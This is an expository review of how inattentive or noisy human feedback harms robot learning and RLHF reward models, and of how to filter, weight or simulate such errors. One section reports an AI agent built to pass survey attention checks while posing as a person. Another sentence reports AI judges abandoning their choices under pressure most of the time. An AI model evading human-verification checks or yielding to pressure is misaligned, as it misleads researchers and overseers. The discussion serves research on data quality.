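REPaIR works only if the robot has a correct reward function. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows why some outside check is needed. It proves that no agent can guarantee a good result if the reward it sees in each state can differ arbitrarily from the true reward. In the worst case, any agent falls short of the best possible total reward by at least half as much as the worst possible agent does.

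The proof pairs each possible world with one where the true rewards are reversed, so a state with a reward of 0.9 in one world has a reward of 0.1 in the other. The corruption also differs, so that the agent sees the same thing in both. The agent therefore behaves identically in the two worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Similarly, a log with praise for the shelf and blame for the rack could come from an accurate trainer who wants plates on the shelf, or from a trainer who wants them in the rack but always presses the wrong button. More feedback of the same kind won't reveal which trainer produced the log.

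Policy shaping avoids this problem by assuming that the trainer is right more often than not. Everitt and colleagues study two other kinds of assumption, for agents that can learn about a state's reward while they are in a different state. If at most q states give false information, the agent can learn a reward for certain by observing it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, because most of those observations will be correct.

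The same counting argument works for training sessions. If a designer is sure that the trainer was inattentive in at most two sessions, and that an attentive trainer always judges correctly, then judgments of the same action from five sessions are enough. Even fifty judgments from one session would not be enough, since the trainer could have been inattentive for all of them. A session in which someone checks that the trainer is watching would serve as the safe state.

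### Starting from a few marks known to be right

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, filter feedback without a reward function by starting from a small set of correct marks. They use these to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether an action in a given state deserves "good" or "bad". As new marks arrive, the algorithm repeatedly draws a random batch from its records and measures how badly each mark fits the classifier's prediction:

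loss = −ln(probability the classifier gave to this mark)

If the classifier gives "good" a probability of 0.9, a "good" mark has a loss of 0.11 and a "bad" mark has a loss of 2.3. When the designer expects 30% of marks to be wrong, the algorithm keeps the 70% with the smallest losses. It also flips some of the marks with the largest losses, then trains the agent and the classifier on the kept and flipped marks. The agent learns by Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH.

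Neural networks tend to learn consistent patterns before they learn random exceptions, so early in training a wrong mark usually has a large loss. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a rod on a moving cart, a version without flipping started with 25 correct marks. Although 30% of the new marks were wrong, eventually about 95% of the marks it kept were right.

Li and colleagues tested the full method on three simulated tasks with a scripted trainer. With 30% of the marks wrong, it outperformed ordinary Deep COACH on all three. At 40% it was still ahead, but its results in Cart Pole were unstable, and in Lunar Lander it no longer reached the score that counts as a successful landing. "Up to 40%" is therefore the limit at which the filter still helps, though the agent doesn't always solve the task at that level. When feedback was unlimited, even unfiltered Deep COACH eventually learned Cart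 Pole with 40% of the marks wrong.

The starting set was small, with 20 to 25 marks in Cart Pole and 150 in Lunar Lander, but a person would have to know how to do the task to provide it. The researchers made it by asking an expert program for the best action in various states, then marking that action "good" and all the others "bad". When the starting set also contained errors, the method still worked with 10% or 20% of marks wrong but began to deteriorate at 30%.

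Li and colleagues name distraction as one cause of bad feedback, but their method assumes that every mark is equally likely to be wrong and that the designer knows this probability. A lapse in attention breaks both assumptions. Suppose the designer correctly expects 14% of marks to be wrong overall, but the trainer gives marks at random throughout the first batch. Half of those marks are wrong, and the filter discards only 14% of them. Even if every mark it discards is wrong, 42% of the marks it keeps will be wrong too.

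Drawing batches at random reduces this problem later, because each batch then mixes marks from many periods. It doesn't help when all the marks on one kind of action come from the same lapse. If the trainer called out "good" every time the robot put a plate near the edge of the counter, the classifier may learn that this is right. When the trainer starts paying attention again and presses "bad", the correct marks will have the largest losses, and the algorithm may flip them. The method can handle clustered lapses only if the starting set or other attentive feedback already covers those actions.

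Later work keeps some of these assumptions. *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025) filters labels that people give in real time, but acknowledges that its filter is tuned for symmetric noise and may not fully handle biased errors. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* simulates accidental mistakes by flipping each label with a fixed probability.

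### Treating correctness as a hidden variable

A filter doesn't have to decide which marks to throw away. Deep Policy Shaping, which Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) present in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, reduces the influence of marks that are hard to believe. It extends policy shaping to tasks with too many states for a table by training a neural network to estimate y, the probability that an action is right. The network never observes whether the action is right, only the trainer's mark. If the trainer is correct with probability C, the probability of a "good" is

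C × y + (1 − C) × (1 − y)

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this.

Suppose the network gives an action a 5% chance of being right, and the trainer presses "good". With C = 0.75, the probability of that mark is 0.275. An ordinary network that treated the mark as certainly correct would give it a probability of 0.05 and change its estimate sharply. In Deep Policy Shaping, the mark changes the estimate about one eleventh as much. If more "good" marks arrive, the estimate rises and each mark has more influence.

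The filter doesn't use reward, though the agent also learns from an ordinary one. Wei and colleagues compared Deep Policy Shaping with an agent that had no feedback, using a simulated two-jointed arm. The area under the learning curve was 16% higher when all the marks were correct and 4% higher when 75% were, though the second gain was not significant. When 60% were correct, Deep Policy Shaping did about as well as no feedback, while DQN-TAMER did 6% worse. The simulated trainer responded every ten steps and stopped after 10,000 steps, according to the longer *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, so these results come from about a thousand marks.

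The researchers gave the agent the true value of C each time, and they leave tests with a wrong value to future work. With a trainer whose attention lapses, any fixed value is wrong most of the time. The formula has an easy remedy, though, because nothing in it requires C to be the same for every mark. If q is the estimated probability that the trainer was watching, and an attentive trainer is right 95% of the time, the designer can use

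C = 0.95 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q)

A mark with q = 0.95 then gets C = 0.93, and one with q = 0.1 gets C = 0.55. If the network is undecided about the action, the first mark affects it about nine times as strongly as the second. This would handle clustered lapses fairly well when q is close to 0 or 1. When q is around 0.5 for a whole spell, the network would still treat ten marks as independent evidence and become too confident.

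Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate C, the trainer's accuracy, during training instead of asking the designer for it. Their agent alternates between estimating which actions are best and how reliable each trainer is, using the ordinary reward as a starting point. In a small version of Pac-Man, an agent that always assumed an accuracy of 0.8 did badly when the simulated trainer's true accuracy was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while an agent that estimated the accuracy did well in all three cases. When the true accuracy was 0.8, the agent that assumed 0.8 did better.

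They then gave the agent four simulated trainers, who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The agent asked for feedback on the actions it was least sure about. Its area under the learning curve in Pac-Man was 661, compared with 547 without feedback and 632 when it asked about random actions. Even the worst trainer is useful here, because when a trainer is known to be wrong 70% of the time, the agent can learn from the opposite of what they say.

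This method gives each trainer one accuracy for all of training, so it wouldn't detect a good trainer's lapses in attention. But a designer could enter each session as a separate trainer. If a trainer paid attention on Monday but not on Tuesday, Tuesday's session would then get its own low accuracy without affecting Monday's feedback.

A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish careless praise from careless blame. If the trainer in the earlier example always presses "good" when not watching, a "good" gives odds of only 4 to 1, but a "bad", which this trainer presses only while watching, gives odds of 19 to 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) draws on methods that estimate the two kinds of error separately, though its feedback comes from an automatic judge of whether a computer task is complete. The same correction would suit a trainer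 who praises out of habit.

### Trust that changes over time

An agent could also look for bad periods in its own learning. In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) track how much the agent's policy shifts, whether its preferred action stays the same and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. Their method uses these signs over a recent window to calculate a trust weight between 0 and 1, then multiplies the size of each learning update by that weight. In their tests, average trust fell when rewards became misleading and recovered when they were accurate again, which is roughly what a robot needs when its trainer leaves and comes back.

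The test used a simulated running robot with corrupted rewards, not human feedback. With random corruption, the average return rose from 805 to 854, a small gain given how much the runs varied, while the worst result improved from 383 to 634. The improvement was clearest when the corruption affected only certain states, with the average rising from 1,054 to 1,914.

The method may also miss consistent errors. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to recognise digits and swapped some of the labels for the first 30% of training, for example by labelling every 3 as an 8. The network's uncertainty still fell quickly. A trainer who says "good" to everything might also look trustworthy, because the feedback is consistent.

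Delayed feedback needs different treatment because the trainer means it but gives it at the wrong moment. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two people watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second between viewings. For one person, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

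GAINS leaves these inconsistencies in the data and estimates the whole range of returns that could follow an action instead of just the average. It explores by choosing the action whose worst outcomes are least bad. This might also help with missed mistakes. In the earlier example, a mistake worth −1 that the trainer saw one time in ten looked better on average than a small fault worth −0.3. If the robot compares only the worst tenth of outcomes, the scores are −1 and −0.3, and the ranking is correct. But one accidental intervention can make the robot avoid a good action. GAINS had a 22% higher success rate than RLIF, a method that treats each intervention as an exact label, but GAINS also needs a reward for completing the task.

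### Judging a whole spell at once

Since lapses come in spells, a filter could use the marks it can check to judge the ones it can't. The following calculation is derived from the earlier example and is not a published method. Suppose the trainer makes ten marks in ten minutes, and six are for actions whose quality is already known from the robot's reward or from other days. The trainer was either watching throughout and marking with 95% accuracy, or pressing at random throughout. The robot starts with a 20% probability that the trainer was pressing at random.

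If all six marks are correct, this chance falls to 0.5%. With one wrong mark it is 9%, with two it is 66% and with three it is 97%. In the last case, the robot should almost ignore the other four marks, including any for its first plate. A filter that checks each mark separately would correct the three errors but still treat the other four as reliable.

The calculation changes if an inattentive trainer always says "good". If the robot hears "good" for five right actions and one it knows is wrong, the chance that the trainer's attention lapsed is 87%. If all six actions were right, the chance is 25%, because an attentive trainer would have praised nearly all of them too. The robot could settle the matter by asking the trainer to watch it put away the plate again.

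## Inattentive annotators and the training of language models

A trainer who stops watching a robot often stops giving feedback, but an annotator who stops reading usually still has to choose an answer from every pair. Lapses in attention therefore produce wrong or arbitrary labels instead of missing ones, so the data set looks complete even if the annotators read little of it.

Unlike the robot, the developer can show an annotator the same pair again, show it to someone else, or wait for all the labels before deciding whom to trust.

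### Adding lapses to the preference model

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r, and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means people choose each answer half the time, and a gap of 2.2 means they choose A 90% of the time. Training infers the gap from people's choices. If they choose A with probability p, the fitted gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

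Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, add lapses to this model in the simplest way. The annotator either reads the pair and answers according to the true preference, or flips a coin. If L is the share of coin flips, then

recorded preference = (1 − L) × true preference + L/2

If annotators answer 20% of comparisons at random, a true preference of 90% is recorded as 82% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1). The fitted reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52, a 31% drop.

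Random labels shrink the score gap more for clear preferences than for close ones. At the same lapse rate, a preference of 60% loses 20% of its gap, and one of 99% loses 54%. Random labels favour even the worst answer in 10% of comparisons, so no fitted gap can exceed 2.2. If people choose one bad answer over a good one one time in ten, and another bad answer over the same good one one time in a hundred, the true scores of the two bad answers differ by 2.4. Their fitted scores differ by only 0.6, so the reward model underestimates how much worse the second answer is.

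Random lapses leave the ranking of answers intact, but habits can change it. Suppose that 20% of labels come from annotators who aren't reading, and that they pick the longer answer 80% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. Two equally good answers are then recorded as 56 to 44 in favour of the longer one (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56), and the reward model learns to favour length. A longer answer can rank higher even when it is slightly worse, because annotators who read both would have to prefer the shorter one more than 57.5% of the time to reverse the ranking. Collecting more labels from the same people only adds evidence for the wrong ranking.

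### How reward models absorb bad labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how much wrong labels harm reward models by training them on a public set of preference labels from Anthropic after swapping a random share of the labels. An annotator who guesses at random is right half the time, so swapping 10% of labels is equivalent to a lapse rate of 20%, meaning that annotators guess on 20% of comparisons.

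At that level, the reward model's accuracy at predicting which answer people chose fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, which random errors mostly don't change. The average gap between the two scores is much more sensitive. In a model with 86 million parameters, it halved when 16% of labels were swapped, and in one with 2 billion, it halved when 33% were swapped. A developer who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a serious problem.

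The models trained on corrupted labels also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which left the labels with no information about quality. Random lapses may therefore lead a model to prefer longer answers even if no annotator does.

To test how swapped labels affect a language model's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on clean labels then scored the selected answers. With half the labels swapped, the selected answers scored no better than answers chosen at random, yet the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of answers to choose from increased.

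The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the clearest preference or the 30% that were closest. The smaller model reversed its preference on 23% of pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. People probably guess more on close pairs, but they would get about half of them right by guessing. Wu swapped all of those labels, so the experiment exaggerates the harm from guessing.

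### Checks and the habits they miss

Developers usually have no answer key, because careful people can disagree about which answer is better. They can instead check for inattention by showing annotators some pairs twice and comparing the two choices. They can also include pairs in which one answer is clearly better, or look for long runs of choices on the same side.

How well a check catches careless answers depends on what annotators do when they aren't reading. The table gives the share of careless answers that would fail each check, assuming the annotator is careless both times on a repeated pair.

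| Check | Picks at random | Always picks the left | Always picks the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the pair in the same order | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeat the pair with the order swapped | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Known answer, on a random side | 50% | 50% | Only where the longer answer is wrong |
| Look for long runs on one side | Almost none | Nearly all | Almost none |

Swapping the order of the two answers takes no extra work and catches people who always click on the left. Randomising the order across the whole data set also makes their choices effectively random, which shrinks the measured gaps between answers but doesn't favour either one. The habit of picking the longer answer is much harder to catch, because the annotator picks the same answer in either order. A developer could check for it by including known-answer questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

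### How many repeats a developer needs

Liu and colleagues derive a formula for repeated pairs. If η is the share of pairs that the annotator reads, and δ is the chance that a careful annotator is effectively guessing when they see the pair again, then the two choices match with probability

1/2 + η × (1 − δ)/2

With η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, this is 86%. The formula assumes that someone who read a pair the first time will also read it the second time. If lapses on the two occasions are independent, the annotator's two answers match only 79% of the time, and the formula would give 64%, rather than 80%, as the share of pairs they read.

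A small number of repeats gives only a very rough estimate of η. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Position* repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats from each annotator. By the formula above, 20 repeats would give a margin of error of about 34 percentage points on η, and 100 would give about 15. Twenty repeats are enough to identify most people who guess on everything, but not to distinguish an annotator who reads 80% of pairs from one who reads 95%. In their example of a $5,000 project, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 and gives 100 repeats per annotator.

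Expert review takes more work. Liu and colleagues calculate that, even under optimistic assumptions, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs from each annotator in three of the four data sets they examined. Most of those pairs were close calls, so disagreeing with the expert was weak evidence of whether the annotator had read them. Repeating pairs avoids this problem by comparing each annotator's answers with their own earlier ones.

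Asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor way to check that those choices were recorded correctly. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. For some pairs, the software presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to object 91% of the time, and their explanations were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. These people weren't necessarily inattentive when they chose, since earlier experiments found the same effect with photographs of faces.

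### Known-answer questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of known-answer question on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and judged which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the nine pairs were checks. For half the participants, the checks were ordinary-looking pairs for which a reward model predicted the safer answer with near certainty. For the others, the checks included an instruction such as "please select Response 2".

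| Accuracy on the other seven pairs | Passed both checks | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking checks | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking checks separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better, as one would expect if people take more care with obvious test questions. But the difference between 11 points and 7 is not strong evidence, because one extra mistake changes a person's accuracy by 14 points. Annotators who failed the checks were still right about four times in five, so discarding all their work would waste many useful labels.

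Two questions are far too few to detect occasional lapses. Someone who guesses on 20% of pairs and answers the rest correctly has an 81% chance of passing both, and someone who guesses every time has a 25% chance. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred questions.

If the reward model used to choose the questions has learned to favour longer answers, the correct answer may be the longer one in most of the pairs it is most certain about. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would then pass. A person should check the selected questions, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

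### Speed and runs of identical labels

Software can record when annotators submit each label, so developers can look for lapses in attention without adding any questions. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) used these times to study the work of three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. The students' agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

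Labeling speed was a poor guide to quality. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of this decrease came before agreement dropped. The times were also nearly the same whether or not all three students agreed on a tweet. A very short time can still show that someone did not read a long answer, but these tweets were short enough to read quickly.

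Over the same period, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, mainly because of two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. That may be part of the explanation, but the runs are close to what chance would produce. The finished data set is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and labels drawn at random in those proportions would have an average run of 1.6. If the later batches contained few positive tweets, the average could reach 1.8 even when the students read every tweet. Comparing each batch's runs with its own mix of labels would help to separate the two explanations.

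In preference labelling, runs of choices on the same side are easier to interpret if the software randomises which answer appears on the left, because a careful annotator then chooses each side about half the time. A run of ten should happen about once in 1,000 labels and a run of 20 about once in a million, so a run of 20 is a good reason to look more closely.

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the students' labels for the same tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three students labelled it within a minute and 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time were in a similar state and applied the same standards. But most of the widely separated labels came from later batches, when the students may also have been tired or busy with exams. And three people who reach the same tweet within a minute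 may be sitting together and comparing answers, even though the software hid their labels from one another. Their high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the labels were accurate.

### AI agents that pass attention checks

An annotator can also avoid reading by giving the work to a chatbot. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys and tested it on common data-quality checks, including instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. It passed 99.8% of them across 6,000 trials. Current models are considerably stronger, so a check that only tests whether the respondent can read and follow instructions no longer shows that a person is paying attention.

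Recruitment platforms have other ways to detect AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, in which the company's own checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood tested the questions inside a survey, not a platform's separate checker, so the two results don't conflict. Gordon's study covered five AI systems whose operators were presumably not trying hard to evade this tool. Even for those five, catching all 125 surveys is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%.

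Ordinary fraud may be the more common problem. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports evidence that people trade worker accounts and fill in surveys in a language they barely speak. All of this research concerns surveys, so it shows what annotators could do but not how many do it.

A developer might decide to use AI judges openly because they don't get tired, but they can be unreliable in other ways. Wu also asked AI judges to choose between answers and then pressed them to change their choices. The typical model did so 91% of the time. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may change their choices less often.

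### Carelessness or no settled opinion

Careful annotators can also give inconsistent labels. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have no settled preference to report, so they make up an answer on the spot. In one data set, the same person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another, someone gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed only in wording.

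The paper's main result is that inconsistent annotators affect conclusions about safety. According to its abstract, filtering them out flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points out of 100.

The details support a weaker claim. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing one shifts the overall average by about 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts come from simulated votes by five annotators at a time. Using only consistent annotators flipped the verdicts on 17 prompts, and using only inconsistent ones flipped 11. Together, these would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine both filters. In that case, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped about 11%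 of verdicts, which would still be a substantial effect.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much their ratings vary overall. An annotator who rates a worried parent's question about self-harm differently from a request for instructions will have varied ratings within that theme and look inconsistent. The filter may remove some of the more discerning annotators.

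Ghafouri and colleagues argue that simple inattention doesn't explain their findings, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the content and wording of the prompts. The first point is weak if the checks were few or easy. The second doesn't rule out inattention, since lapses can also depend on content. People are likely to stop reading during a dull exchange of greetings, for example, just as people who used *Attune* stopped following robots when a scene became predictable.

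The remedy depends on why an annotator's answers vary. A careless label is useless, so the developer should discard it. But if someone would choose answer A three times out of four, each choice is a noisy report of a real preference, and the Bradley-Terry model can use it. One way to distinguish the two cases would be to show the pair again with a larger reward for care. Careless answers should become more consistent, while answers that reflect an unformed preference should continue to vary.

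Filtering can also remove minority views. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Ouyang and colleagues selected annotators in 2022 partly by how often they agreed with others, while Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose not to, apart from banning a few people whose work was very poor. On a set of political questions, an annotator who guesses agrees with the majority half the time, while one who sincerely holds the opposite view never does, and so looks worse than the guesser. Showing annotators the same pair twice avoids this problem, because someone with a sincere minority view gives the same answer both times. It is less fair to someone who is torn and may answer differently the second time.

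Consistency checks also can't detect annotators who understand the task differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may still label consistently. Removing either one would make the labels agree more without showing which meaning the developer wanted.

### Shifts that annotators share

If annotators drift in the same direction, comparing their ratings will not reveal the drift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that this could happen when people label distressing material for long periods under poor conditions. They suggest that strained annotators may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but no evidence that this drift has occurred.

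A small shift in the labels could matter after training. Suppose that 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. Annotators would then choose the comforting answer over an equally good one 53% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12, the log of 53/47. When developers train a language model against the reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer relative to the other by e^(gap/penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, that factor is 3.3.

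Shared conditions also reduce how much information a large workforce provides. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent annotators. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labelling, so the value of 0.1 is illustrative.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that an annotator's preference for validating answers will rise with the amount of distressing content they have seen, but testing this requires records that only the companies hold. The other four concern finished models. For example, an affected model should be unusually comforting on prompts about trauma or loneliness but not on neutral ones, and should offer support where other models would refuse. Outsiders could test these predictions, but the results would be hard to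 interpret because a company may have made its model comforting on purpose. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, whose work differs from choosing between two answers.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A developer can use everyone's labels while trusting some annotators more than others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how often each of several observers is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. They intended it for doctors' records, and many annotation projects have since adopted it.

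Annotators' reliability can be estimated from how often they agree with one another. Suppose that the first of three annotators agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while those two agree with each other 52% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are equally likely to err whether the right answer is A or B, and all three do better than chance, then the first must be right 90% of the time and the others 60%. When the first chooses A and the others choose B, a majority vote would pick B. Weighting by reliability favours A by 4 to 1, because the first annotator's choice gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, while the other two together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, to 1 for B.

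The method uses expectation maximisation, as I-SABL does. It starts from a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, then alternates between estimating each annotator's error rates and improving the answers. The agent that Erskine and colleagues tested in 2025 estimated its trainers' accuracy in a similar way.

Preference data often doesn't suit the method, which needs several people to judge the same items. A standard preference data set may have only one label per pair. A developer could send a sample of pairs to three or more people and use the results to weight each person's other labels. The method also assumes that each pair has one right answer, so it will give a high error rate to an annotator who holds a minority view. If two of three annotators pick the longer answer whenever they stop reading, they will often agree with each other, and the method may rate the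 careful third annotator as the unreliable one.

### Training that expects wrong labels

When a developer can't tell which labels are wrong, the reward model can at least allow for some of them. If ε is the chance that a label is flipped, and p is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice, the training loss uses

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

in place of p. This is the same formula that Deep Policy Shaping uses for a trainer's marks, with C = 1 − ε, and it likewise reduces the influence of surprising labels. A lapse rate of 20% corresponds to ε = 0.1. The recorded preference of 82% in the first example then leads back to a true preference of 90%, and the fitted gap returns to 2.2.

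The correction works only if the errors are random. Suppose inattentive annotators make 20% of the judgements and choose the longer answer 80% of the time. Two equally good answers are then recorded as 56 to 44 in favour of the longer one. Correcting for random flips changes this to 57.5 to 42.5, which increases the bias towards length by about 25%. The right correction would subtract the inattentive annotators' actual contribution, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, from 0.56 and divide by the attentive share, 0.8, which gives 50%. To do that, the developer has to know how often annotators are inattentive and how often they choose the longer answer when they are. Known-answer questions with correct answers of different lengths could provide an estimate of both.

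In Wu's 2026 experiments, swapping 30% of labels did much more harm on close pairs than on clear ones, so a single value of ε for the whole data set can't describe the damage. A developer could give each label its own ε, based on the annotator's reliability and their performance on checks in the same session. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise suggest giving less weight to inconsistent annotators instead of excluding them, but they note that nobody has yet shown whether this produces better reward models.

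### Schedules and pay

Preventing lapses would be better than correcting for them. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes a system that chooses who should label each item based on their past accuracy, mood and tiredness. Taking mood and tiredness into account reduced labelling errors, while the resulting models improved less. The annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that tiredness made them less accurate. The results therefore show that such a system can use information about fatigue if it has it, but not how well it could measure fatigue in real people.

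Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend, but have not tested, having annotators complete each batch within a fixed period. This might stop annotators from putting work off until they are rushed, but it would also bring their labels closer together in time. If annotators tire at the same hours or work under the same strain, labels from the same afternoon would agree because they share the same errors. Clustered errors average out slowly, so a developer who wants to check the labels on a pair against one another should collect them at different times, even if measured agreement falls.

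Developers can also pay annotators extra for careful work. In the study with known-answer questions, participants who passed the checks received a bonus worth half their basic pay. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the study can't show whether it made them more careful.

In theory, the form of the bonus matters. If annotators receive a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark, they can save effort by doing only slightly better than it requires. Checking more of their work makes passing more predictable, which lets them aim even closer to the mark. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare this scheme with pay proportional to an annotator's score, measuring how far each falls short of an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful everyone is. By their formulas, increasing the number of checked items from 25 to 100 cuts the shortfall to about 25% of its original size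 with proportional pay, and to about 42% with a pass mark.

These results assume that the score measures how carefully an annotator works. If the score were based only on repeated pairs, an annotator could earn the full bonus by always choosing the longer answer.

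## Testing whether a correction works

A designer can first test a correction on simulated trainers, which are programs that are given the right actions and produce feedback by fixed rules. The designer then knows exactly when each lapse in attention occurs and can repeat the same lapses for every learner. A study with people should follow, because their attention will lapse in ways the designer did not anticipate.

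### Simulating lapses

The designer should separately vary the share of actions the trainer watches, the length of the lapses, what the trainer does during them, and how often the attention detector is wrong.

The hidden Markov model that a robot can use to track attention can also generate it. Let a be the share of actions watched and L the average length of a lapse, counted in actions. Before each action, the simulated trainer changes state with these probabilities:

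return from a lapse: 1 / L

start a lapse: (1 − a) / (a × L)

With a = 0.8 and L = 5, these are 0.2 and 0.05, as in the earlier example. With L = 50 they are 0.02 and 0.005, so the trainer still watches 80% of actions but the lapses last ten times as long.

It isn't obvious which lapse lengths are realistic. In *Sharing the spotlight*, Glukhova, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) had 11 people steer towards one of two leaf shapes in virtual reality. Participants' states of attention lasted from a few trials to several tens of trials. The researchers smoothed the data over five trials first, so they may have missed shorter lapses. One of these trials is also very different from watching a robot move a cup for a minute. A designer could reasonably try average lapse lengths of 2, 10 and 50 actions. Long lapses need more repeated runs, since a run of 1,000 actions with a = 0.8 and L = 50 contains only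 about four lapses.

During a lapse, the trainer should stay silent in some runs, press at random in others, and always press "good" in the rest. A correction may handle one of these behaviors but fail on another. TAMER, for example, already ignores silence but treats a careless "good" as real feedback.

A simulated attention detector needs two error rates, one for reporting attention during a lapse and one for missing real attention. Its errors should also come in runs. If a detector is wrong on 20% of actions independently, a robot that takes a majority vote over a five-action lapse will misjudge the lapse 6% of the time. But a camera that mistakes someone reading a phone for someone watching the robot may be wrong for the whole lapse, in which case voting won't help.

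Three shares, three lengths, three behaviours and four detector settings give 108 simulated trainers, which is manageable for a small task. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, ran 36 trainers 100 times each, varying accuracy and availability in steps of 20 percentage points. They found that a small amount of mostly accurate feedback greatly sped up learning. However, they specified availability only as a percentage and did not set how long an absence lasts. Feedback on one step in five teaches an agent something different from 200 steps with feedback followed by 800 without, although availability is 20% in both cases.

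The designer should also test the correction on lapses that depend on what the robot is doing. Glukhova and colleagues found that features of the task did not predict changes in attention, but people who used *Attune* disengaged when a scene became predictable. For annotators, some lapses should affect a whole team at once, to represent the shared strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe.

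### What existing simulated trainers include

Researchers still use the simulated teachers that Lee, Smith and colleagues introduced in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from preferences. Each teacher compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour and has access to the true reward in both.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward |
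| Stochastic | Usually picks the better clip, but is less reliable when the two are close |
| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips fall below a set reward |
| Equal | Calls the clips a tie if their rewards are similar |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

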